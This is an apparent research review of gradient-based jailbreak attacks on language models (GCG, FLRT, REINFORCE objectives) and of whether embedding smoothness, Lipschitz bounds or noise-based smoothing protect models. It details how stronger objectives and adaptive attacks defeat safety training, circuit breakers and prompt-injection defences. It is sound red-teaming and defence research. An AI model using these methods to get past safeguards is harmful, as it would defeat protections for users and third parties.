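GCG and similar attacks usually try to make the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that, for one harmful request, the probability that Llama-3-8B would begin its answer with "Here" was $4 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with $8 \times 10^{-15}$ for "Sure". An attack therefore starts at a loss of 12.4 nats (natural-log units) with "Here" and 32.5 nats with "Sure".

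Both openings express the same willingness to comply, but one is 500 million times less likely before the attack begins. Thompson and Sklar expect the search to need much more effort to produce the less likely one. The standard attack would start closer to its target on a model that tends to begin with "Sure" than on Llama 3, whatever the strength of that model's safety training. But they report these probabilities for only one model and one request, so we can't tell how much of the gap between models comes from this mismatch.

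The other problem arises after the attack has produced its target. Llama 2 and Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, often write the affirmative opening and then refuse anyway. They can do this because the harmful request still influences every later token, and the loss covers only the opening. For answers that begin with the target,

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{compliance} \mid \text{opening})$$

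and the attack increases only the first factor. Suppose that one prompt gives the opening a probability of 0.95, but the model then complies only 10% of the time. A second prompt gives the opening a probability of 0.50, and the model then complies 80% of the time. The second prompt produces a harmful answer 40% of the time and the first less than 10%, but the attack prefers the first because its loss is 0.05 instead of 0.69. (These numbers are invented.)

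Thompson and Sklar found that the search often discovered prompts that contained part of the target string, which encouraged the model to repeat it. Repeating the string does not ensure that the model will comply with the request, so Llama 2 was especially likely to return to refusing. On a model that keeps complying once it has begun, the same prompt would count as a successful jailbreak.

Their alternative starts by fine-tuning a copy of the model until it complies with harmful requests. The copy writes the beginning of an answer, and the attack then looks for a prompt that makes the original model's next-token probabilities match the copy's throughout that text. This fits the target to each model, since the copy tends to write in the original's style. It also extends the objective past the point where the original model might switch to refusing.

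The resulting attack succeeded on 99% of AdvBench requests for Vicuna-7B, 96% for Llama-2-7B, 95% for Phi-3 and 93% for Llama-3-8B. With GCG, Llama 2's rate on AdvBench had been 56%. Most of the gap between Llama 2 and Vicuna was gone, but the new objective wasn't the only reason, because Thompson and Sklar also improved the search and allowed longer prompts. The attack also aimed to keep prompts fluent, and here the models still differed. The successful prompts had an average perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model) of 13 for Vicuna, 33 for each of the Llama models and 287 for Phi-3.

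In the same paper, Thompson and Sklar optimised a single prompt on Llama 2, Phi-3 and Vicuna together. It worked on about 90% of unseen requests for each of those models, but on only 3% for Llama-3-8B. Attacks fitted to Llama 3 itself succeeded 93% of the time, so anyone who tested it only with the shared prompt would have wrongly thought it nearly invulnerable.

### Changing only the objective

To separate the objective from the search, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, kept the rest of the attack as it was. In one of their examples, GCG had raised the probability of the target on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B above 60%, and the model still completed the answer harmlessly. Their objective rewards harmful answers of any wording. At each step the model writes several answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$ to the prompt $x$, and a judge gives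 each a harmfulness score $r_i$. The attack then follows the gradient

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(r_i - \bar{r}_{-i}\right) \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average score of the other answers. This makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The standard target string remains among the answers as a hint, since a well-trained model would otherwise produce almost nothing harmful to learn from at the start.

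They tested the new objective with GCG and with a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that treats each token as an adjustable mixture of vocabulary tokens, then rounds each mixture to a single token.

| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, new objective | PGD, fixed target | PGD, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
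| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |

Llama 3's resistance to GCG was partly an artefact of the attack's objective. Changing the objective doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 and narrowed the gap to Vicuna from 51 percentage points to 22. The change made less difference for Llama 2, whose gap to Vicuna narrowed from 54 points to 39 with GCG and didn't narrow at all with PGD.

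Even the narrowing under GCG is partly a ceiling effect, because Vicuna had only 14 points left to gain. In odds (successes per failure), Vicuna's lead over Llama 3 fell from 11-fold to 7-fold, but its lead over Llama 2 rose slightly, from 13-fold to 15-fold. Something other than the target string must make Llama 2 hard to attack with these methods.

The GCG results may be less reliable because the attack was optimised against the same judge that scored it. But Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic errors in a random sample of answers. Their PGD attack, which used a different judge during optimisation, also did better with the new objective on every model.

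In a further test on Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based choice of candidates with random swaps, but used the new objective to select the best candidate. This clearly outperformed ordinary GCG, which uses gradients and a fixed target. Gradients still helped when the objective was the same, but the fixed target hurt the attack more than random swaps did. Low GCG success on a model is therefore poor evidence that its gradients are uninformative.

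On the circuit-broken Llama 3, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 23%. The rate reached 50% when the attack started from harmful answers that the undefended model had written, but that figure covers only requests for which an attack on the undefended model had already succeeded.

In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) note that common benchmarks still don't include the stronger objectives and search methods as standard, "risking a false sense of security". Their toolbox lets researchers change the objective and the search method independently. When they compared 14 search methods on jailbreaks with equal computation, some rarely used methods outperformed the usual defaults.

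### Adaptive attacks on published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the broadest test of whether apparent resistance comes from badly fitted attacks. They attacked 12 published defences, which included extra instructions in the prompt, special training, filters that screen the text, and hidden signals that reveal tampering. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work. Besides gradient-based attacks, they used reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes prompts and learns from their scores, and an evolutionary search, in which a language model modifies earlier prompts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

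A reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against circuit breakers on 100% of the requests. It wrote ordinary text, so circuit breakers can be defeated without the unrealistic access that an embedding-space attack requires. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which an evolutionary search raised to 96%. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, still let through 71% of that search's attacks.

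On a selection of scenarios where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, human attackers collectively succeeded every time. Testing with even a strong automated attack can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

These results show that near-zero success rates were usually due to weak attacks, but they don't show that all the defences are equally weak. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences and warn against comparing the numbers. They also allowed themselves ample computing power and deliberately didn't address how much effort each defence took to break.

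### Is a higher cost a real defence?

In practice, the effort an attack takes may matter most. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that perfect robustness is not a sensible goal and that defenders should aim to make attacks take too much effort for realistic attackers. Security engineers have long rated locks and ciphers by the work needed to break them. By this standard, a defence that every determined attacker can break may still be worthwhile, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters usefully stop some unsophisticated attacks. But they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

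A defence makes an attacker use more computation only if it increases the computation needed by the most efficient attack that works. *Risk Under Pressure* measured the average computation per request that each attack had used when it reached success on half of the requests. For GCG, this rose from 20 trillion floating-point operations on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 400 trillion on Qwen2.5-7B. For the stock templates, it rose only from 8 to 23 trillion. An attacker who can choose the method would use the templates, so the twentyfold increase for GCG offers little protection. The paper tested no adaptive attacks, which might need even less computation.

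The twentyfold figure also overstates how much harder the search becomes. Most of the extra compute goes to running a model with about 15 times as many parameters, which leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for additional search.

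## What does it mean for an embedding space to be smooth, and should smoothness help or hurt?

Better-fitted attacks close some of the gaps between models but not others, so the models themselves probably differ, perhaps in smoothness. Smoothness can mean that the loss changes slowly as an attacker moves a vector, which should make attacks harder. It can also mean that the loss changes almost linearly, which should make a gradient-based search easier.

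### The table and the function

Strictly speaking, an embedding table can't be smooth or rough, because it is a finite list of vectors and has no slope. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) separates the table from the rest of the model, which is a function that takes the looked-up vectors $X$ and ends in a softmax (a formula that converts scores into probabilities).

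When people call an embedding space smooth, they almost always mean that the loss from the first section, $L(X)$, is a smooth function of the looked-up vectors $X$. This function depends on everything after the lookup, so two models with identical embedding tables could have very different loss functions. The table still matters because it determines where the real tokens lie and how far apart they are.

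### Slope, curvature and the Lipschitz constant

The slope at a vector $e$ is the length of the gradient there:

$$\text{slope}(e) = \|\nabla L(e)\|_2$$

The length of the gradient gives the fastest rate at which the loss can change, in nats per unit of distance. In the "garden" example the gradient was (0.8, −0.6), so the slope was 1. This is the right measure when the attacker's move has a maximum length. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the attacker can move every coordinate by the full limit at once, so the right measure is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, here 1.4. The choice makes little difference in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions the sum can be up to 64 times the length.

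Curvature describes how the slope itself changes. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $u$ is a direction of length 1, the curvature along $u$ is $u^{\top} H u$. Moving a distance $t$ in that direction changes the loss by approximately

$$t \, (\nabla L \cdot u) + \tfrac{1}{2} t^2 \, (u^{\top} H u)$$

GCG scores tokens using only the first term. The second term grows with the square of the distance to the candidate token, so the score quickly becomes less accurate as that distance increases.

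The Lipschitz constant belongs to a whole region $S$ instead of a single point. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points of the region:

$$\text{Lip}(L; S) = \sup_{x \neq y \in S} \frac{|L(x) - L(y)|}{\|x - y\|_2}$$

Some functions have no such constant. The exponential function, for example, gets steeper without limit (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020, *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*). If the region contains the straight line between any two of its points, the constant equals the largest slope in the region (see the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). A layer of the network has many outputs instead of one, so its local constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a very small change in its input.

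### A small slope protects

Suppose a model refuses a request, and an attack succeeds once the loss on the target string has fallen by 10 nats, which makes the target about 22,000 times more likely. The attacker has to move an embedding vector by about 5 if the loss has a slope of 2 all the way, but only by 0.5 if the slope is 20. In general, if the loss has to fall by a margin $m$ and its Lipschitz constant over the region is $K$, no perturbation shorter than $m/K$ can succeed.

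Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, derived a limit of the same form for models that reason in steps. They assume that a change in one step's result reaches the next step multiplied by at most $\gamma$, which is below 1, and that a change in the input adds at most $C$ times its size at every step. If the final result may change by $R$, then even after unlimited reasoning the guarantee covers only input changes up to

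$$\|\delta\| \le \frac{R(1-\gamma)}{C}$$

With $R = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, this is 5 for $C = 1$ and 0.5 for $C = 10$.

Slope alone can't rank models, because by the formula $m/K$ a model with ten times the slope and ten times the margin of another is equally hard to break. The guarantee also needs a small slope throughout the region. A small slope at the starting point proves little, since the loss may be flat there and fall steeply a short distance away, which would be a case of gradient masking.

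There is also a limit to how flat a useful model can be. Suppose that swapping one token turns an acceptable request into one the model should refuse, and that the swap raises the loss on a compliant opening by 10 nats. If the two tokens' embeddings are 2 units apart, the slope must be at least 5 nats per unit somewhere on the line between them. A model that distinguishes between similar requests must be steep in places, so some steepness is a by-product of good refusal training.

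### High curvature misleads a token search

The table shows the change in loss for moves straight down a slope of 2, first as the straight-line score predicts and then with a constant curvature of 1 or −1.

| Distance moved | Predicted change | True change, curvature 1 | True change, curvature −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | −6 | −1.5 | −10.5 |
| 5 | −10 | +2.5 | −22.5 |

With a curvature of 1, a token at distance 5 gets the best score but is the worst choice of the three. As with "kennel" in the first section, GCG's exact check would reject it, but only after it had used a place in the batch. If most of the shortlisted tokens are like this, the search makes little progress even though better tokens exist elsewhere in the vocabulary. With a curvature of −1, the distant token lowers the loss even more than its score predicts. Curvature therefore hurts the attacker mainly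 when it bends the loss upwards.

An embedding-space attack is affected less because it recomputes the gradient after each small step. In the example with curvature 1, it would follow the loss down to its lowest point at distance 2, then stop or turn in another direction. A token search can't take small steps, because even the nearest token may be too far away for the gradient to be useful.

High curvature needn't remove any successful inputs. Suppose that the loss along some line changes by $-2t$ at distance $t$, and that a second model adds a fine ripple:

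$$-2t + 0.1 \sin(100t)$$

The ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.1, so the loss still falls by 10 at a distance of about 5, and nearly every input that broke the first model also breaks the second. But the curvature now reaches 1,000, and the derivative at the starting point is +8 instead of −2, so following the gradient there moves the attacker in the wrong direction. The Lipschitz constant rises from 2 to 12, which shrinks the guaranteed safe distance from 5 to 0.83, although the true distance has barely changed. The second model looks more vulnerable by this measure, even though an attacker who relies on gradients would see it as more robust.

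A smoother model should therefore be harder to break if "smoother" means a smaller slope, and easier to break with a gradient-based token search if it means less curvature. A small slope should weaken bounded embedding attacks and token searches alike, while high curvature should weaken token searches more. Ciosek and colleagues' embedding attack did far better on Qwen3-4B than their GCG runs did, which fits high curvature. However, an unhelpful arrangement of the tokens or the short length of the GCG runs could also explain the difference.

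### Why raw measurements depend on units

Slope and curvature depend on the unit of distance, which a model's behaviour doesn't determine. Suppose a developer multiplies every vector in the embedding table by $c$ and has the model divide by $c$ before doing anything else. The model still gives the same answer to every prompt, but the slope and the Lipschitz constant, measured with respect to the scaled vectors, fall by a factor of $c$ and the curvature by a factor of $c^2$.

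The rescaling does not affect GCG. In the first section, the swap from "garden" to "basket" was a move of (−1.0, 0.5) with a gradient of (0.8, −0.6), which gave a score of −1.10. With $c = 10$, the move becomes (−10, 5) and the gradient (0.08, −0.06), so the score is still −1.10. For a bounded embedding attack, however, a radius of 0.5 around the new vectors covers only what a radius of 0.05 covered before. The attack would probably fail more often, and the developer could report a more robust model even though its answers had not changed.

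This happens in Google's Gemma models, whose code looks up each embedding and then multiplies it by the square root of its dimension. For 3,072-dimensional embeddings, the factor is about 55, so adding a perturbation of length 0.5 before the multiplication is equivalent to adding one of length about 28 after it. Anyone comparing Gemma with another model at "the same radius" therefore needs to know where the attack adds its perturbation.

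Measuring distances in units of token spacing $s$, the typical distance from a token to its nearest neighbour, corrects slopes as well as radii. In the example, the nearest token to "garden" is "barn", 0.82 away. Slope times spacing is then 0.82 nats, both before and after the rescaling. The same correction gives a useful measure of how far to trust GCG's scores. If $g$ is the slope and $\kappa$ the curvature along it, the size of the curvature error relative to the predicted change at distance $s$ is

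$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \kappa s^2}{g s} = \frac{\kappa s}{2g}$$

For a slope of 2 and a curvature of 1, this ratio is 25% at distance 1 and 125% at distance 5. When it exceeds 100% and the curvature is positive, a swap that the gradient predicts will lower the loss raises it instead. Multiplying the embedding table by $c$ does not change the ratio. Because the ratio grows with distance as well as curvature, high curvature is harmless to GCG if the tokens are close enough together, and even moderate curvature is harmful if they are far apart.

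Dividing by the spacing corrects only for uniform scaling. A developer could stretch one coordinate by a factor of ten and have the model shrink it back at the input. The answers and GCG's scores would stay the same, but a token's nearest neighbour might change, and a ball of a given radius would contain different perturbations. Only differences in loss between actual prompts don't depend on such choices.

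Wang and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified form of attention without a softmax, the guaranteed limit on input changes shrinks as the embedding vectors get longer. This result applies within one model whose weights stay fixed. A model with longer vectors in its table isn't necessarily weaker than another, because its weights may compensate, as they do in the rescaled model. Their experiments measured how consistently four language models answered differently worded prompts, so they don't test attacks on vectors either.

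### Self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole model would be attractive, since it would give a guarantee against every attack at once. The difficulty starts with self-attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. For position $i$, the layer computes

$$f_i(X) = V \sum_j P_{ij} x_j, \qquad P_i = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top} A^{\top} x_j\right)$$

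where $A$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The output is a weighted average of the vectors $x_j$, multiplied by $V$, and the weights $P_{ij}$ depend on products of the vectors with one another.

Kim and colleagues proved that this function has no Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Their argument is easiest to follow when each vector is a single number and $V$ is 1. If $x_i = 0$, all its products are zero, so every position gets the same weight and the output is the plain average. A small change in $x_i$ shifts weight towards some positions and away from others, and the effect on the average is greater the more the other numbers differ. At $x_i = 0$, the output changes at the rate

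$$a \operatorname{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N) + \frac{1}{N}$$

where $a$ is the one-number version of $A$. Take three positions with the values 0, $s$ and $-s$, and let $a = 1$. The rate is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. Since $s$ can be as large as anyone likes, no finite constant covers every case.

Kim and colleagues' proof applies to the standard attention layer in any model, resistant or not, so it can't explain why models differ. Its practical importance is also limited, because the layer does have a Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the set of real inputs is bounded because it is finite. An unconstrained embedding-space attack isn't restricted to real inputs, but most models rescale each vector to a roughly standard length before it enters an attention layer. *How Smooth Is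 Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) notes that the largest possible length $R$ then depends only on the model's parameters. The spread of the numbers in the proof therefore can't grow without limit, however far an attacker moves an embedding.

But the rescaling step can itself be steep. Because it divides a vector by its length, a small sideways move changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. Near zero the step is so steep that developers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

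### What local bounds depend on

For inputs of limited length, researchers can put an upper bound on the attention layer's constant. In a chat model each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions, and for this case Castin and colleagues proved that

$$\text{Lip} \le \|V\|_2 \sqrt{3(n+1)\, R^4 \|A\|_2^2 + 3n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\|\cdot\|_2$ of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. The bound thus depends on the weights, the length of the vectors and the length of the prompt. When the first term dominates, doubling $R$ quadruples the bound, while doubling $n$ raises it by about 40%.

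Castin and colleagues also measured the local constant on real text, by computing how much individual attention layers of two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, could stretch a small change. They used texts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles. In most cases the constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, so a text 16 times as long would have twice the constant. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, it grew as $\sqrt{n}$, as the bound allows. In the trained GPT-2, however, it sometimes grew even faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because the model's vectors also got longer in longer texts. A comparison of slopes between models should therefore use prompts of similar length. Otherwise, a long system message in one model's template could produce a difference unrelated to its safety training.

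The bound leaves out how the layer distributes its attention. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, add a factor for the sensitivity of the softmax to account for this. If a position divides its attention between two tokens in proportions $p$ and $1-p$, the factor is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.02 when one token gets 99%. It is also small when attention is spread evenly over many tokens. The resulting bound was closer than earlier bounds to the values measured for a large image model, but Yudin and colleagues did not test language models.

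Because the attention pattern changes with the prompt, one model can be steep on some requests and flat on others. Gradients can be misleading in the flat cases, because concentrated attention makes the local slope small without ruling out a successful attack further away. With two tokens, for example, the weight on the first is a function of the difference $z$ between their scores. At $z = 10$, the weight is 0.99995 and its rate of change is only 0.00005, yet lowering $z$ by 20 would move nearly all the attention to the other token.

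### Why multiplied bounds can't rank models

The usual way to bound how much a whole network stretches changes is to multiply the bounds for its layers. If one function stretches changes by at most $K_1$ and the next by at most $K_2$, the two together stretch them by at most $K_1 K_2$. Most layers of a transformer add their result to their input, so a layer whose own constant is $K$ contributes a factor of up to $1 + K$. A model with 32 attention layers and 32 feed-forward layers, each with a constant of 1, therefore has a bound of $2^{64}$, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$.

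The true constant reaches the product of the layers' constants only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose the first layer of a two-layer model multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. If both layers of another model multiply everything by 5, the product and the true constant are both 25. Ranking the two models by the product would put them in the wrong order.

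Bounds calculated for real models are far looser than this. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with limits on their weights and calculated a bound for each. Two of the models predicted the next token about equally well (36.5% and 36.2% accuracy) but had bounds of $10^{110}$ and $10^{134}$. The model that matched an ordinary baseline had a bound of $10^{264}$. Dividing a margin of 10 by that bound gives a guaranteed safe distance of $10^{-263}$, which is too small to be useful. Newhouse and colleagues suspected that the bound was loose because the model's largest activation on a sample of text was only 160.

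Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is intractable even for simpler networks. Researchers can, however, compute the exact slope at a particular input with one forward and one backward pass. This slope is a lower bound on the constant of any region around that input. Repeating the calculation on many prompts gives a distribution of slopes for each model, which can be compared between models after correcting for token spacing and prompt length, though it guarantees nothing about unsampled inputs.

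## Do measurements link smoothness to attack success?

A direct test would measure the slope in dozens of chat models and check whether attacks break the steeper ones sooner. Research on image classifiers comes close. Most research on language models has measured something else, such as the effect of noise in the weights, or changed the smoothness of one model at a time.

### Slope in image models

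Differential attention computes two attention patterns and subtracts one from the other, which removes what they have in common. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (ICLR 2026) compares vision models with and without it on five datasets. The models with differential attention had larger gradients and larger local Lipschitz constants, and attacks succeeded on them more often, as expected from the $m/K$ guarantee. But stacking more of these layers weakened the effect of small perturbations, a protection that faded as perturbations grew, so the size of the perturbation matters as well as the slope.

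Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers that both classified about 45% of unattacked images correctly. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. Over 2,000 test images, the classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as the perturbations grew. The two classifiers were also trained with different optimisers, so the bound may not be the only cause.

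### What a small Lipschitz constant costs a language model

Newhouse and colleagues also enforced Lipschitz bounds on transformers that predict text. They limited the length of the embedding vectors and, after every training step, reduced any weight matrix that stretched its input too much. They removed the layers that rescale vectors to a standard length, since these can be very steep. They also changed how each block adds its result to its input $x$. In a model with $N$ layers, the usual $x + \text{block}(x)$ became

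$$\frac{N-1}{N}\, x + \frac{1}{N}\, \text{block}(x)$$

A block with a constant of 1 can double the bound in the usual design, but here it leaves the bound unchanged.

With a bound of 10, a model with 145 million parameters predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Its loss was 5.05 nats instead of 3.28, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens instead of 27. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to let each weight matrix stretch its input up to 16 times as much and train on four times as much text. That model's bound is $10^{264}$.

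The bound reduced performance much less on an easier task. A model with about two million parameters and a bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare's text, reached a loss of 1.29. This was better than the 1.47 of a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

They report attacks only on the image classifiers, so their results don't show whether a bounded language model would resist GCG. The language model with a bound of 10 would be a poor test anyway, because it predicts text so badly that it could hardly hold a conversation or refuse a request. The accuracy figures also don't show that good language models must be steep, because the bounds are probably very loose.

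### Averaging over noisy embeddings

A developer can also smooth an existing model without retraining it, by running it on several copies of the prompt with random noise in the embeddings and combining the results. Suppose that the output is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a safe answer, and that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. A standard theorem on randomised smoothing then limits the slope of the average to

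$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma} \approx \frac{0.4}{\sigma}$$

however steep the original model is.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence based on this idea. The defence makes ten noisy copies of the user's part of the prompt. The model predicts the next token from each copy, and a majority vote selects which one to use. After 20 tokens the model continues from the clean embeddings, because an answer that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. The table shows results for Vicuna-13B. The last two columns are benchmark scores for usefulness on ordinary requests (higher is better), and a dash marks a combination missing from the published summary.

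| Noise level | GCG prompts that succeed | PAIR prompts that succeed | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| 0.4 | – | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| 0.8 | 9% | – | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

Noise disrupts GCG's prompts much more than PAIR's, perhaps because a GCG suffix depends on the exact vectors of its tokens, whereas a PAIR prompt is ordinary English and works through its meaning.

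Crediting these results to a smaller slope would be a mistake. The noise in the table only changes each vector's length, while the theorem requires noise in every direction. Hase and colleagues also took the attack prompts from a public collection and did not optimise them again with the defence in place. An attacker who knew about the noise could average the gradient over many noisy copies, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised image defences. The experiment shows that finished GCG prompts are fragile, but many other inputs may still break a model with this defence.

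### Flat regions around attacked inputs

Much of the research on curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights, rather than the input, change. A model whose loss bends little is called "flat". *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found a strong correlation between this flatness and robustness across many image classifiers, with coefficients of 0.85 for the values and 0.87 for the ranks. Weight decay and early stopping improved both. Some activation functions, however, made a classifier flatter without clearly making it more robust.

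Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, followed flatness during an attack. Their measure, relative sharpness, uses only the weights $w$ of the last layer. It is the squared length of $w$ multiplied by the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each of those weights. If $\phi$ is the vector that enters the last layer and $p_j$ is the probability of output $j$, then

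$$\text{sharpness} = \|w\|^2 \, \|\phi\|^2 \sum_j p_j (1 - p_j)$$

Walter and colleagues ran ten steps of projected gradient descent on four image classifiers, using two datasets. On one dataset, sharpness rose until about the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. On the other, the unattacked images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack again ended in a flat one. The classifiers were therefore wrong in regions where the loss was very flat, which the researchers call "uncanny valleys".

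The formula suggests why. It doesn't include the correct label, so the measure falls when the model becomes confident, whether it is right or wrong. With two outputs, for example, the sum is 0.5 when the probabilities are equal and 0.02 when one of them is 99%. Low sharpness at an attacked input may therefore mean only that the attack has made the model very confident in its output.

Walter and colleagues then ran GCG for 100 steps with 100 harmful requests on Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. On Vicuna, average sharpness rose and then slowly fell. The pattern was weaker on Guanaco, and on Llama 2 the attacked prompts stayed in comparatively sharp regions. On every model, some attacks moved into flatter regions, but few reached a truly flat one. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the fact that tokens are discrete and current attacks are weak.

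The measured loss was flatter for Vicuna than for Llama 2, which fits Zou and colleagues' finding that GCG succeeded far more often on Vicuna. But the attack's success may cause the flatness. If GCG makes more progress on Vicuna, it raises the probability Vicuna assigns to the target string, which lowers the measured sharpness.

Image classifiers with adversarial training show the same difficulty. The more strongly Walter and colleagues had trained a classifier against attacks, the later its sharpness began to fall during an attack. On the most strongly trained classifiers, attacks stayed in sharp regions for all 20 steps. When Walter and colleagues doubled the radius and ran 50 steps, attacks reached flat regions on these classifiers too. Whether an attack reaches a flat region therefore depends on the attack's strength as well as on the model.

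Flatness can still contribute to a guarantee if the rest of the network is smooth. Suppose that the layers before the last have a Lipschitz constant $L$, that $\phi$ has a length of at least $r$, and that the last layer has $km$ weights. For a model trained to a minimum of the loss, and inputs of length at most 1, Walter and colleagues proved that a perturbation of length $\delta$ raises the loss by at most

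$$\frac{\delta^2 L^2}{2r^2} \times \text{sharpness} + \frac{\delta^3 L^6}{24 r^3}\, km$$

Flatness makes only the first term small. Doubling $L$ quadruples that term and multiplies the second by 64. The second term also grows with the size of the last layer, which has about 131 million weights in a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of 32,000. A flat model with a steep interior therefore has no useful guarantee.

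### From noise in the weights to changes in the input

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to all of a model's weights and recorded how much noise the model tolerated before its benchmark scores fell. They did not measure slope or curvature. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8B Mistral model each kept nearly the same scores up to a certain noise level, then rapidly lost their abilities. Chen and colleagues call the tolerated range a "basin" and found that larger models have wider basins.

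Their argument about inputs relies on the embedding table being part of the weights. Replacing "garden" with "basket" in a prompt has the same effect as leaving the prompt alone and overwriting the table's row for "garden" with the row for "basket". If the model tolerates that change to its weights, it should also tolerate the swap. Let $p$ be the average safety score under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $d$ be the total distance between the old and new embeddings (the square root of the summed squared distances). After the swaps, the average score under noise should be at least

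$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula comes from a sharper version of the smoothing theorem, applied to noise in the weights.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues established a score of at least 0.9 at $\sigma = 0.003$. These values guarantee a score of at least 0.61 at a distance of 0.003, but only 0.02 at 0.01. The guaranteed score falls below 0.5, their dividing line between safe and harmful, at a distance of about 0.0038. Some pairs of tokens are very close together, such as the same word with and without a leading space, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of swaps have a negligible effect, and a token search can choose from all the others.

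Chen and colleagues call this part of their analysis heuristic because it considers only the model's first layer and because an exact guarantee over real tokens is intractable. This analysis also leaves out attacks that greatly change the number of tokens or how the text is split into them. The formula describes a model with noise in its weights, but an attacker usually faces the model without noise.

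A model can have a wide basin without the attacker's loss being flat. The basins appear when a benchmark marks each finished answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues scored the same models by the probability of the text, the landscape was smooth and continuous, with no flat bottom. An attack such as GCG lowers a loss based on the probability of text, so its gradient can guide the attack even while the model still refuses every time.

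Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging change to the weights and found that even a very small one destroyed all the abilities they tested. They argue that this helps explain jailbreaks, because an attacker can imitate a change to the embedding table by changing the input vectors. But their search could alter every layer, and an attacker cannot imitate a change to the later layers this way.

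Researchers have found that training with noise in the weights can widen a basin. In a version of GPT-2 with 127 million parameters, this reduced how much the model forgot during later fine-tuning. The experiment measured forgetting, not resistance to attacks, so it doesn't show whether a wider basin would make jailbreaks harder.

### Uneven stretching in a text classifier

In *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, Sapenov and Sapenov (2026) studied the condition number of a layer. A layer may stretch a small change in its input by different factors in different directions, and the condition number is the largest factor divided by a low one. If these factors are 10 and 0.5, the condition number is 20. If the layer stretches changes in every direction by 10, the condition number is 1, although the layer's largest slope is the same. The condition number therefore measures how unevenly a layer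 stretches changes, which is different from slope and curvature.

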